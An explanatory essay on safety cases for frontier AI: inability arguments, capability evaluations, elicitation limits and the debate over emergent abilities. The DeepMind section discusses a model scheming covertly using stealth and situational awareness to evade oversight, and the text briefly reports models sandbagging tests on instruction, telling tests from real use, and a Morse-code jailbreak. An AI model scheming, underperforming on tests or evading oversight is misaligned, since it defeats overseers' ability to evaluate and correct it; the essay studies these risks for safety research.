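# Safety arguments and AI properties that are recognised only after they appear

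## Safety cases, dangerous capabilities and late recognition

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, oil platforms and military aircraft, and since about 2024 AI developers and governments have taken up the idea for the most capable general-purpose AI models. Many of these AI safety cases rest on claims about what a model cannot do, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a well-defended network on its own. These claims are only as reliable as the developer's knowledge of the model, which has often come late. Forecasters have misjudged when an ability would arrive, testers have found abilities in models already on sale, and users have run into behaviours that no one had thought to test for. Whether a safety argument can hold in those conditions depends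 on what was learned late and which decisions it came too late to inform.

### What a safety case contains

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into four parts. The objective states what "safe enough" means, which in their example is a chance below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with a thousand or more deaths. The argument breaks the objective into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence supports those claims, and may include test results, expert judgement or records of how the developer trained the system. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds: who has access to the model, which safeguards are running, how long the case lasts and how much the system may change in that time. The scope in their example allows for a year of expected gains from better prompts and better surrounding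 software, plus some further training. If the gains exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

The burden of proof lies with the developer. A reviewer starts by assuming the system is unsafe and looks for defeaters, which are specific doubts that, if true, would undermine a step of the case. For example, if the developer cites a model's failure on a hacking test as evidence of safety, a possible defeater is that the testers gave it two hours and no tools.

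Safety cases originated in Britain, which formally introduced them for the nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Accidents then did much to spread the practice. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) reviewed six British industries and found the history of safety cases closely tied to well-known disasters. These included the 1976 accident at a chemical works in Seveso, Italy, and the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people (HSJ, 2013). Regulations of 1992 put some of the Piper Alpha inquiry's main recommendations into law, according to *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), by the British safety regulator, HSE. The regulations required a safety case for each offshore installation,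 and the inquiry wanted it submitted and accepted before operations began, as Baily (1996) notes in *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. The defence ministry followed in 1996.

These changes reflected a shift in who has to work out how to make a system safe. Under the older approach, regulators wrote detailed technical rules for companies to follow. Under the newer one, the regulator sets a goal and the company has to show, by whatever means suit its system, that it has met it. Buhl and colleagues think the newer approach suits AI because nobody yet knows which rules would reliably reduce the risk.

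A safety case can also be worthless. In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. A safety case completed not long before had declared the aircraft safe. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, recalls in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the document left 40 per cent of the risks open or badly mitigated, including the fatal one. He called this "paper safety". Competent engineers who looked could have found the Nimrod hazard, though, because the design put fuel next to hot pipes and the fleet had leaked fuel since the 1970s.

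Nobody designs an AI model's abilities part by part. A developer trains the model on a simple objective, such as predicting the next word of a text, and then finds out what it has learned. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such capabilities as "discovered after training rather than defined before it". Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older tradition of safety engineering, object to how AI researchers have built safety cases in response. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions its makers took throughout its design, and that good results in the final tests are only one part of the case for its safety. AI safety cases have tended to start with a finished model and a list of bad things it did not do when tested. The objection has force, but it doesn't include a method for designing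 out an ability that nobody foresaw.

### The main arguments

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the available arguments by what they claim about the model. An inability argument claims that the system lacks an ability needed to cause the harm. It has several steps, and each has to hold:

1. A red team (people whose job is to think like an attacker) works out how a user or the model itself could cause the harm.
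2. The team designs easier stand-in tasks, chosen so that a model which fails them could not carry out the real thing.
3. The model fails the stand-in tasks even after further training aimed at making it succeed, and there is reason to believe that such training would have brought the ability out.
4. The model will go on failing for as long as the case lasts, whatever changes its users make to it.
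5. The red team is about as good at finding routes to harm as the people and systems it is standing in for.

Clymer and colleagues single out the last step as hard to justify, since no red team will think of every strategy.

A second argument, which Clymer and colleagues call control, grants that the model may be able to cause the harm but claims that safeguards such as monitoring, restricted access and output filters would prevent it. To support this claim, a red team acts as a model or user trying as hard as possible to cause the harm, and fails to get past the safeguards. The argument therefore still depends on a narrower claim of inability, that neither the model nor its user can get past the safeguards, even if the model is capable of making a weapon.

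The developer may also argue that the system will not use its abilities harmfully, even if it could. This trustworthiness argument concerns propensity, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. The evidence is good behaviour across a wide range of tested situations, together with some reason to expect the same behaviour elsewhere. That reason is hard to provide because real use differs from testing, rare inputs may trigger behaviour that no test covered, and models increasingly tell the two settings apart, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Clymer and colleagues add a deference argument for a more distant stage, in which AI advisers that have earned trust vouch for other systems.

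Inability arguments came first because they were the easiest to support. In 2024 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, wrote that models lacked the capabilities needed for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so capability tests were enough. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on inability and later ones to need other arguments. This change has already begun for biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

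### Thresholds and tests

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer must have stronger safeguards in place. For example, OpenAI sets one at the point where a model can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a group that tests AI models, compared the twelve company policies then published and found such thresholds in nine.

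To learn whether a model has reached a threshold, developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do something that could enable severe harm. Testers may ask the model expert questions, have it attack a simulated network, or compare novices who have its help with novices who don't. The result depends heavily on elicitation, which is testers' efforts to draw out the model's abilities through prompts, tools and further training. Bengio and colleagues conclude that current methods do not reliably find dangerous capabilities before release.

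### Three ways of finding out late

People who call a capability "identifiable only after it appears" may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

Late recognition may mean that people knew which ability to worry about but could not predict when a model would have it. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters when an AI system would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on a test of fixing failed laboratory experiments. Most said after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team by April 2025. Some researchers attribute part of the difficulty of prediction to emergent abilities, which appear in larger models but not smaller ones and are not predicted by extrapolating from the smaller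 ones. Others attribute the apparent suddenness to how the tests are scored.

They may instead mean late detection, where a model already has a named ability but no test has picked it up yet. The same virology test is an example. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, which published it, reported in *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8 per cent. By then, publicly available models had passed the experts. If the test had been ready a year or two earlier, its makers could have watched the scores pass the human level, however wrong the forecasts were.

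The remaining possibility is an unnamed property that nobody had thought of until they saw it. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models given extra training to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they did about as well on standard benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. The harm is small compared with an epidemic, and researchers found the effect once they measured for it. But a developer who wanted a friendlier assistant and checked only the standard benchmarks would have had no reason to look for the effect.

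In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) explain why these models so often have properties that are detected late or have no name. A language model accepts any text on any subject, so an area of competence can go unnoticed until somebody enters an input that draws on it. Their example is a fantasy game built on OpenAI's GPT-3 model. With the right inputs, players got it to discuss any topic and so gained access to most of the underlying model's abilities.

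Whether a flaw counts as one that developers had named but detected late, or as one they had never named, depends on how broadly they define their categories. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code, a flaw discovered only after release. Giving out bomb-making instructions is an obvious thing to test for, but doing so in Morse code is not. A developer could claim to have named nearly everything by using categories as wide as "misuse", but such wide categories don't tell testers which prompts to try.

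Each of these failures damages a different part of the safety case. A bad forecast undermines the plan for when to test and when to have safeguards ready. Late detection makes the evidence false, because the developer reports that the model lacks an ability it has. An unnamed property doesn't make any test result wrong, but it leaves the argument incomplete, because the argument rules out too few harms.

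### In advance of what?

"After it appears" also leaves open what a warning was supposed to come before. There are four moments that matter.

Buhl and colleagues suggest that a safety case could inform a decision as early as whether to begin a training run. No finished model exists at that point, so any warning has to come from forecasts based on smaller models or past trends. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, requires safeguards almost this early for its most serious category. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

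The next stage is internal use, which can begin months before any customer sees the model. Clymer and colleagues count a developer's use of a model for its own research as a deployment that needs its own justification. This matters because, as Bengio and colleagues note, leading companies have more capable systems in-house than the ones they sell. At this stage the developer can test the actual model, so prediction is no longer essential, provided the tests are good and someone runs them before the research starts.

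Most AI safety cases address the moment of public release, which is the closest match to the offshore rule that a safety case must be accepted before operations begin. OpenAI may finish training a model that reaches its lower "High" threshold, but commits not to deploy it until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. Many more people probe a model once it is released, and many of the late discoveries were made soon afterwards.

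The last moment is when harm becomes irreversible. A warning that comes after release may still be in time if the developer can withdraw the model, block a type of request or tighten monitoring before then. Buhl and colleagues therefore want developers to keep reviewing the case after deployment and to revise it when, for instance, somebody finds a new way round the safeguards. The time this leaves varies a great deal. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off in an afternoon, but if it has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it run, it cannot recall the copies.

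So an ability that nobody could predict before training can still be easy to catch before release, and a behaviour that nobody had named at release may do no lasting harm if the developer hears of it in time and can act. The first question is which of the four moments a warning can still come before when an ability arrives unpredicted, when tests detect it late, or when nobody had named it. The second is whether a safety case can be sound if no warning comes before the moment that matters.

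## What a failed search for a capability proves

If an inability argument is right, the developer does not have to rely on any safeguard. Clymer and colleagues want such an argument to hold even for a model running on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power, so a thief who copied the model could do no more harm with it than a paying customer. In return, the developer has to establish that something is absent. Stripped down, the reasoning goes like this:

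1. Causing the harm requires a model with ability X.
2. If this model had X, the tests would have revealed it.
3. The tests did not reveal X.
4. So this model cannot cause the harm, whether by itself or in somebody's hands.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each premise needs evidence of its own.

### What the premises need

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through the argument as it applies to cyberattacks. They begin with who might attack what, and how. One example is a technical non-expert who uses a model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. No developer can test every combination of attacker, target and method, so Goemans and colleagues propose testing the attacks that demand the least skill. They reason that a model that cannot help with an easy attack is unlikely to help with a hard one.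 X is then whatever capability the easiest attack requires.

That choice can go wrong because governments keep some methods of attack secret, so a company may not know which attack is easiest, and because a model's strengths need not match human ideas of what is easy or hard. The template also covers only attacks that resemble known ones. For new kinds, Goemans and colleagues rely on watching for them after release and taking the model offline if necessary, so they are no longer arguing that the model lacks the capability.

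Whether the tests would have revealed X depends partly on how well the stand-in tasks match real ones. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The pass mark has to be based on human scores. In the example, X means lifting a non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, so testers have to know how both would score without the model. Testers also have to try hard enough. When the concern is the most capable attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training until further effort brings little gain. One of the defeaters they list is that testers under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly.

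A model that refuses to write an attack program gets the same zero as one that can't, so "the tests did not reveal X" doesn't show that the model lacks X. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that companies should test a version without safety training as well as the version they sell. They found that Google's published tests of Gemini 1.5 covered only the version with safeguards. At the time, Google let customers retrain the model on data of their choice, which made the safeguards trivial to remove. Meta said it ran some of its hacking tests "without guardrails", but the models still refused requests.

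All of this concerns the model on the day of the test. Models can improve after release, and Buhl and colleagues listed how to account for this as one of the open questions for inability arguments.

### How much a negative result is worth

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as simply true or false and leave probabilities to later work. The basic calculation is short. Let P(X) be the chance, before any testing, that the model has the ability, and let d be the chance that the test finds X if it is there. Assume that the test never reports an ability the model lacks. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the model has X even though the test found nothing:

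P(X | nothing found) = P(X)(1 − d) / [P(X)(1 − d) + 1 − P(X)]

The top line is the chance that the model has X and the test misses it. The bottom line is the total chance of finding nothing, which adds the chance that the model lacks X. Suppose experts initially put the chance that the model has X at 20 per cent, and the test detects X nine times out of ten when it is present. The top line is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 and the bottom line is 0.02 + 0.8 = 0.82, so after a failed search the chance that the model has X is 2.4 per cent.

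| Chance that the test finds X if it is there (d) | Remaining chance of X, starting from 20% | Remaining chance of X, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 33% |
| 0 (nobody tests for X) | 20% | 50% |

A developer who has run hundreds of tests is still on the bottom row for any ability that none of them covers. The right-hand column matters because the starting figure rises as models improve. If last year's model nearly passed, there is more reason to doubt a failure by this year's model than there was to doubt the same failure three years ago.

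Even a good test may not be good enough for severe harms. For a failed search to lower the chance that the model has the ability from 20 per cent to one in a thousand, d has to be 99.6 per cent. Running more tests helps only if they miss for different reasons. Three independent tests that each catch the ability half the time lower the chance from 20 per cent to 3 per cent. If all three miss it because they stop the model too early, the chance stays at 11 per cent, the same as after one test.

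Nobody knows d for a real dangerous-capability evaluation. To measure it, a developer would need many models that certainly had X, and would count how often the test caught them. The other steps of the argument add further doubt. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated that 95 per cent confidence in a seven-component fragment of a cyber inability case would require 99.3 per cent confidence in each component, because 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. They thought such confidence would be very hard to reach, particularly where a component involves a judgement about the future. The calculation assumes that every component has to hold and that the doubts are independent. Several different lines of evidence for the same claim would ease the requirement, but most published cases rely heavily on test scores.

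### Lower bounds and upper bounds

The best available evidence about d is how far scores rise when testers try harder. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can put a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one. A model that breaks into a server during a test has shown that it can, but one that fails may lack the skill or may have needed better instructions, better tools or further training. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do.

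In the first published results on a test of exploiting buffer overflows, a common type of memory flaw in software, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 5 per cent. When other researchers gave the same model better tooling, it scored 71 per cent at the first attempt and 100 per cent when allowed several. A developer who had based an inability argument on the original score would have been wrong, because the model itself had not changed.

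Recent models show the same kind of gap, much of it due to how long testers let them work. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, describes runs of up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. For about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Those long runs cost about $10 each on average. One of AISI's larger exercises, a simulated attack called The Last Ones, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and according to AISI's *More compute, more capability* no model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The same work estimated that the leading models, when given 2.5 million tokens, could complete four times out of five a hacking task that would take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens,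 they could do the same for a task of about 14 hours.

A test with a fixed compute limit also becomes less reliable as models improve. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared up to twelve models from 2025 and 2026 on seven benchmarks and found that newer models generally scored higher on long runs. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the two oldest models levelled off early while the later ones mostly kept improving. On AISI's short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving when the testers stopped them at 50 million tokens. A budget that was ample for an older model can therefore miss more of what each new model can do. In the hacking runs, the testers told the models whether they had succeeded. That seems fair, since an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked, but the same feedback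 would inflate a model's score on work where success is hard to judge.

A model's measured performance also still depends on its tools. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) kept the model and the tasks the same and changed only the scaffold, the software that supplies a model with prompts and tools. One of Anthropic's Claude Opus models scored 56 per cent with the worst scaffold and 84 per cent with the best. On the harder questions, Anthropic's more capable models were, if anything, more sensitive to the choice of scaffold.

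Barnett and Thiergart are right that, logically, no list of failures proves that the next attempt will fail. But a safety case only has to make success improbable, and some failures are much better evidence of that than others. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, all six models that McFadyen and colleagues tried levelled off within the usual token budget, and raising the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added about 0.3 points. A flat curve like that is decent evidence that more of the same effort won't help, although different tools still might. If scores are still climbing when the testers stop, the result should not appear in an inability argument. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens and might succeed 30 per cent of the time at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a capability threshold.

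A failed search is also stronger evidence when the model fails by a wide margin. For years developers could point to long tasks that models failed so badly that no likely improvement in tools would have closed the gap. METR's estimates of how long a task a model can handle depend on such tasks, as Understanding AI explains, because the failures set the estimate's upper limit. By early 2026 such tasks were running out. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as 12 hours, with an upper confidence limit of 60 hours. AISI had the same problem when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its suite of short hacking exercises with only 2.5 million tokens.

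### Trying harder than the attacker

A developer worried about misuse can reply that it needs to know only what likely misusers could get out of the model, not the most the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart accept in principle that if the testers are better than the attackers at drawing out an ability and still find nothing, the attackers should find nothing either. The testers have advantages, because they can use a version without safety training and train it further on the dangerous task. The strongest attacker that the safety case covers then determines how hard the testers must search.

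The advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights or somebody steals them. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believed in 2024 that determined states could steal weights. A state might also have training data that the testers lack, such as a private collection of software flaws. Even an ordinary criminal can afford the budgets that uncovered AISI's late successes, at $10 a run, and attackers can keep trying as long as the model is available, using tools that did not exist when the testers finished. The argument is therefore most convincing when the attackers are amateurs, who have neither the expertise nor the patience to outdo a professional team.

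The reply does not carry over to harm that a model might cause on its own initiative. Testers cannot use human attackers as the standard in that case, because the model might use skills that no tester had managed to draw out. Further training can bring out a skill when testers have examples to train on, but nobody has examples of a kind of attack that no human has thought of. A model might also deliberately do worse on a test than it could. AISI found in 2025 that models could sometimes do this when told to, though it had no evidence of their doing so spontaneously. The harm could also come earlier, since a developer that discovers a skill people could misuse can hold back the release, but a model acting on its own could do damage inside the company before anyone had finished testing it.

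### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind tried to make an inability argument for this harder case. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (2025), Phuong and colleagues argued that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. They identified two abilities that a model would need for any such plan, rather than trying to list every harmful thing a scheming model might do. These are stealth, the ability to act without its overseers noticing, and situational awareness, the ability to know and use facts about its own circumstances.

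The central premise of the case is how much situational awareness and stealth the model would need to cause harm. DeepMind set the requirement at a basic level for situational awareness and at the level of the most skilled humans for stealth. It based the stealth requirement on an analogy with employees. It reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the companies they work for, so a model under comparable oversight would have to be equally skilled to succeed. DeepMind then reported five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, and concluded that Gemini fell short. Because the harm would require both abilities, showing that the model lacks either one would be enough to rule it out.

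*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside review of the argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months in all, with little contact with DeepMind. They praised the argument for being unusually explicit about its structure and weak points, several of which DeepMind had listed itself. They also set out to show that the system was not safe, an approach safety engineers recommend to counter people's bias towards safety cases they wrote themselves.

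They challenged the analogy with employees by looking for people who had caused great harm under ordinary oversight without unusual stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused losses estimated at $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012 an error in new software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

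CrowdStrike is the better counterexample because Knight Capital's losses fall short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm. DeepMind had not said how much harm counted as severe, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which was $1 billion for financial losses. DeepMind could also object that both events were accidents, while its argument concerns a model that hides its intentions. But if a careless change can get past ordinary checks and do that much damage, a deliberately harmful change that looked careless might get past them too, and the model would then need access to the right system more than exceptional stealth.

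Another weakness of the premise is that a model's surroundings can supply part of what the model lacks. A model may learn about its situation from instructions, stored notes from earlier sessions and access to company tools, without having to work anything out. DeepMind mostly tested the model by itself, and its case did not specify what software, memory or permissions the model would have when deployed. The case also did not make clear whether "internal deployment" meant the AI laboratory or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

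The test results were also weaker evidence than their number suggested. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests depended on whether the model noticed that it had to change a settings file to finish its task, and the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They judged that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the claim. To weigh the results, they asked how much more likely such failures would be if Gemini lacked the ability than if it had it, which is the comparison represented by d in the formula. They did not estimate this numerically because the inputs were too subjective. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use.

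Even if the result had been sound, DeepMind would have needed to say when it would stop applying. DeepMind expected its conclusion to cover "immediate successors" within four months, but named no measurable change that would end its validity. For this ability in particular, that is a serious omission. A model that understands its own situation makes a better assistant, and stealth draws on planning and creativity, which customers also want. Deception draws on the ability to work out what other people believe, which is useful in almost any conversation. So between one safety case and the next, DeepMind's engineers would be working to improve the skills behind the abilities whose absence made the model safe. Inability arguments about hacking have the same problem, because finding a flaw in a program is close to what companies sell coding assistants to do.

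The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had meant it as exploratory research, and they held it to the stricter standard. They regarded its gaps as typical of the field. In a follow-up, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried using the case as one component of a larger argument. Their example was a hypothetical robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for machines that work alongside people. They concluded that such customers would benefit from component safety cases for the models they buy, which the customers could build into their own control arguments, but that AI developers do not currently supply these cases.

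## Whether sudden abilities are produced by the metric

A model's clear failure at a dangerous task gives some assurance that the slightly better version that follows it will also fail, but much less if abilities appear suddenly rather than gradually. Since 2022 researchers have argued over whether the suddenness is real or comes from the way testers score the models.

### The 2022 claim

A language model's cross-entropy loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text, so a lower loss means better predictions. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected tasks on which scores did not follow such a curve. They called these abilities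 emergent and inferred that nobody could predict them simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

The tasks had little in common. They included three-digit addition, unscrambling the letters of a word, answering questions in Persian, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Scores typically stayed at the level of guessing while the computing power used in training grew by several orders of magnitude, and then rose steeply. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1 per cent of three-digit additions right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent.

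Experts had already misread a flat performance curve. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and about three times as many parameters, later did better than chance.

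A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 tasks on which two larger models, GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, had not, possibly because PaLM had better training data. Wei and colleagues did not claim that each ability appears at a fixed model size. A rule that applied only to models above a certain size could therefore miss an ability that a smaller model had gained from better data.

### How steady progress can look sudden

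Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Most of the tests in question gave credit only for a completely correct answer. On such a test, they argued, a model could get steadily better at each part of the answer while its score barely moved until nearly every part was right.

If a correct answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is right is p^L. The average number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p).

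| Chance that each token is right (p) | Chance that all 10 are right | Average number wrong out of 10 | Chance that all 100 are right | Average number wrong out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2 | 0.0000000002 | 20 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.00003 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

On the 100-token task, a model that improves from 80 to 90 per cent accuracy per token halves its errors, but its score is still practically zero. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent would be hard to see on a graph of p, but it raises the score from 37 to 90 per cent.

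Schaeffer and colleagues used the smooth curve for loss to relate p, the chance of getting one token right, to model size. Suppose the loss per token falls as (N/c)^(−a), where N is the number of parameters and a and c are positive constants. Since the loss is −log p, the chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is exp(−L(N/c)^(−a)). A model therefore needs L^(1/a) times as many parameters to reach a given success rate on L tokens as on one. If a were 0.5, a model would have to be 100 times as large to do as well on ten tokens as on one.

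*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) proves a similar result for tests that require several fields to be correct at once. Each added field makes the jump steeper and later. Alpay and Alakkad then gave such a test to a set of current language models. The exact-match score stayed near zero until a single system succeeded, while a graded score rose smoothly.

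Small tests exaggerate how suddenly an ability appears. A model that gets each token right half the time will produce a perfect ten-token answer about once in a thousand attempts. On a test of 100 questions, it will probably score zero and appear unable to do the task at all.

The assumption that errors are independent is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. For instance, one mistake in carrying can spoil several digits. They used the formula as an approximation and checked whether real models behaved roughly as it predicts.

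### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested GPT-3 and its close relatives, in four sizes from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they gave credit only for exact answers, performance on the longer answers jumped as the models got larger. When they scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to be added, deleted or changed to correct them, performance improved smoothly. When they generated many more questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact answers.

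Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. If the jumps came from the models, they should appear under most reasonable ways of scoring. The researchers found possible jumps under at most 5 of 39 metrics. In Wei's hand-compiled list of emergent abilities, more than 92 per cent appeared under just two metrics: exact match, and multiple choice with credit only when the model ranks the right option highest. BIG-bench often applies several metrics to the same task, so this figure isn't explained by nearly everything being scored in those two ways. Schaeffer and colleagues also took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice scores had jumped, and found that the jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth.

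Finally, they set out to create jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the score rose sharply at a certain size. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a sequence correctly.

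The image experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language model. The arithmetic experiment shows that the metric did create the jumps on two tasks in one family of models. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that they were not ruling out emergent abilities in language models. Schaeffer went further when addressing the public, saying of artificial general intelligence in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming".

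### Wei's replies and the loss threshold

Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation in their original work. On six BIG-bench tasks, they found that the loss improved in small models whose scores were still flat. But they could not predict from the loss how large a model would have to be before the scores rose.

Wei's main reply, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, was that a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it let people predict the score they care about, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could. Wei also defended exact match, because someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Some jumps also appeared under other metrics. When models had to transliterate words from the phonetic alphabet, the loss itself had a large kink, and on another task several metrics that give partial credit rose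 sharply at the same point as exact match.

Critics had also objected that the graphs looked sudden because of their logarithmic axes and that they included too few model sizes. Wei redrew the arithmetic graph with a linear axis, and the spike between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. Wei accepted that the curve might turn out to be continuous with enough sizes in between. But a person looking only at the flat part still could not tell where it ends.

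Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested this question more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of text, and compared scores on 12 sets of questions with each model's loss instead of its size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight of the sets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, two multiple-choice exams and two sets of mathematical word problems, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise.

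For the two exams, Du and colleagues replaced the pass-or-fail score with the probability that the model gave to the right option, but the threshold remained. The Brier score, for which lower is better, improved before the threshold, but they argue that this was not progress at the exam. Consider four-option questions whose right answers are spread equally over A, B, C and D. A model that always puts all its probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that always gives each option a quarter scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question. Going from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore shows only that a model has learned to spread its probability across the options.

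They applied the same reasoning to the LaMDA results and calculated that only the largest model had done better than guessing. Their calculation assumes that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each score by the number of options. If the calculation is right, the smooth curve hid the point where the ability appeared, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to use such curves as a warning.

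Another company could not adopt the figure of 2.2 as an alarm level, because it depends on the training text and on how the developer splits text into tokens. The exam results may also partly reflect the answer format. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) attribute jumps on MMLU to models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. A model that knows some biology but has not learned to reply with a letter will look ignorant. In a test of dangerous knowledge, that would be a failure of elicitation, and an attacker could get the knowledge by asking in another way.

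### Jumps in the underlying probability

Schaeffer and colleagues assume in their explanation that p improves smoothly. Researchers have since looked for jumps in p itself, mostly in models small enough to train many times.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied models of 14 to 410 million parameters. They trained ten models at each size, each with a different random seed, which sets a model's starting values. In one task, the model was given a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat and had to predict the next one. The answer was a single token, so errors could not compound across tokens. The probability of the right token still stayed very low for much of the training, then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. The jump happened at different times in different runs, and in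 some of the smaller models it never happened.

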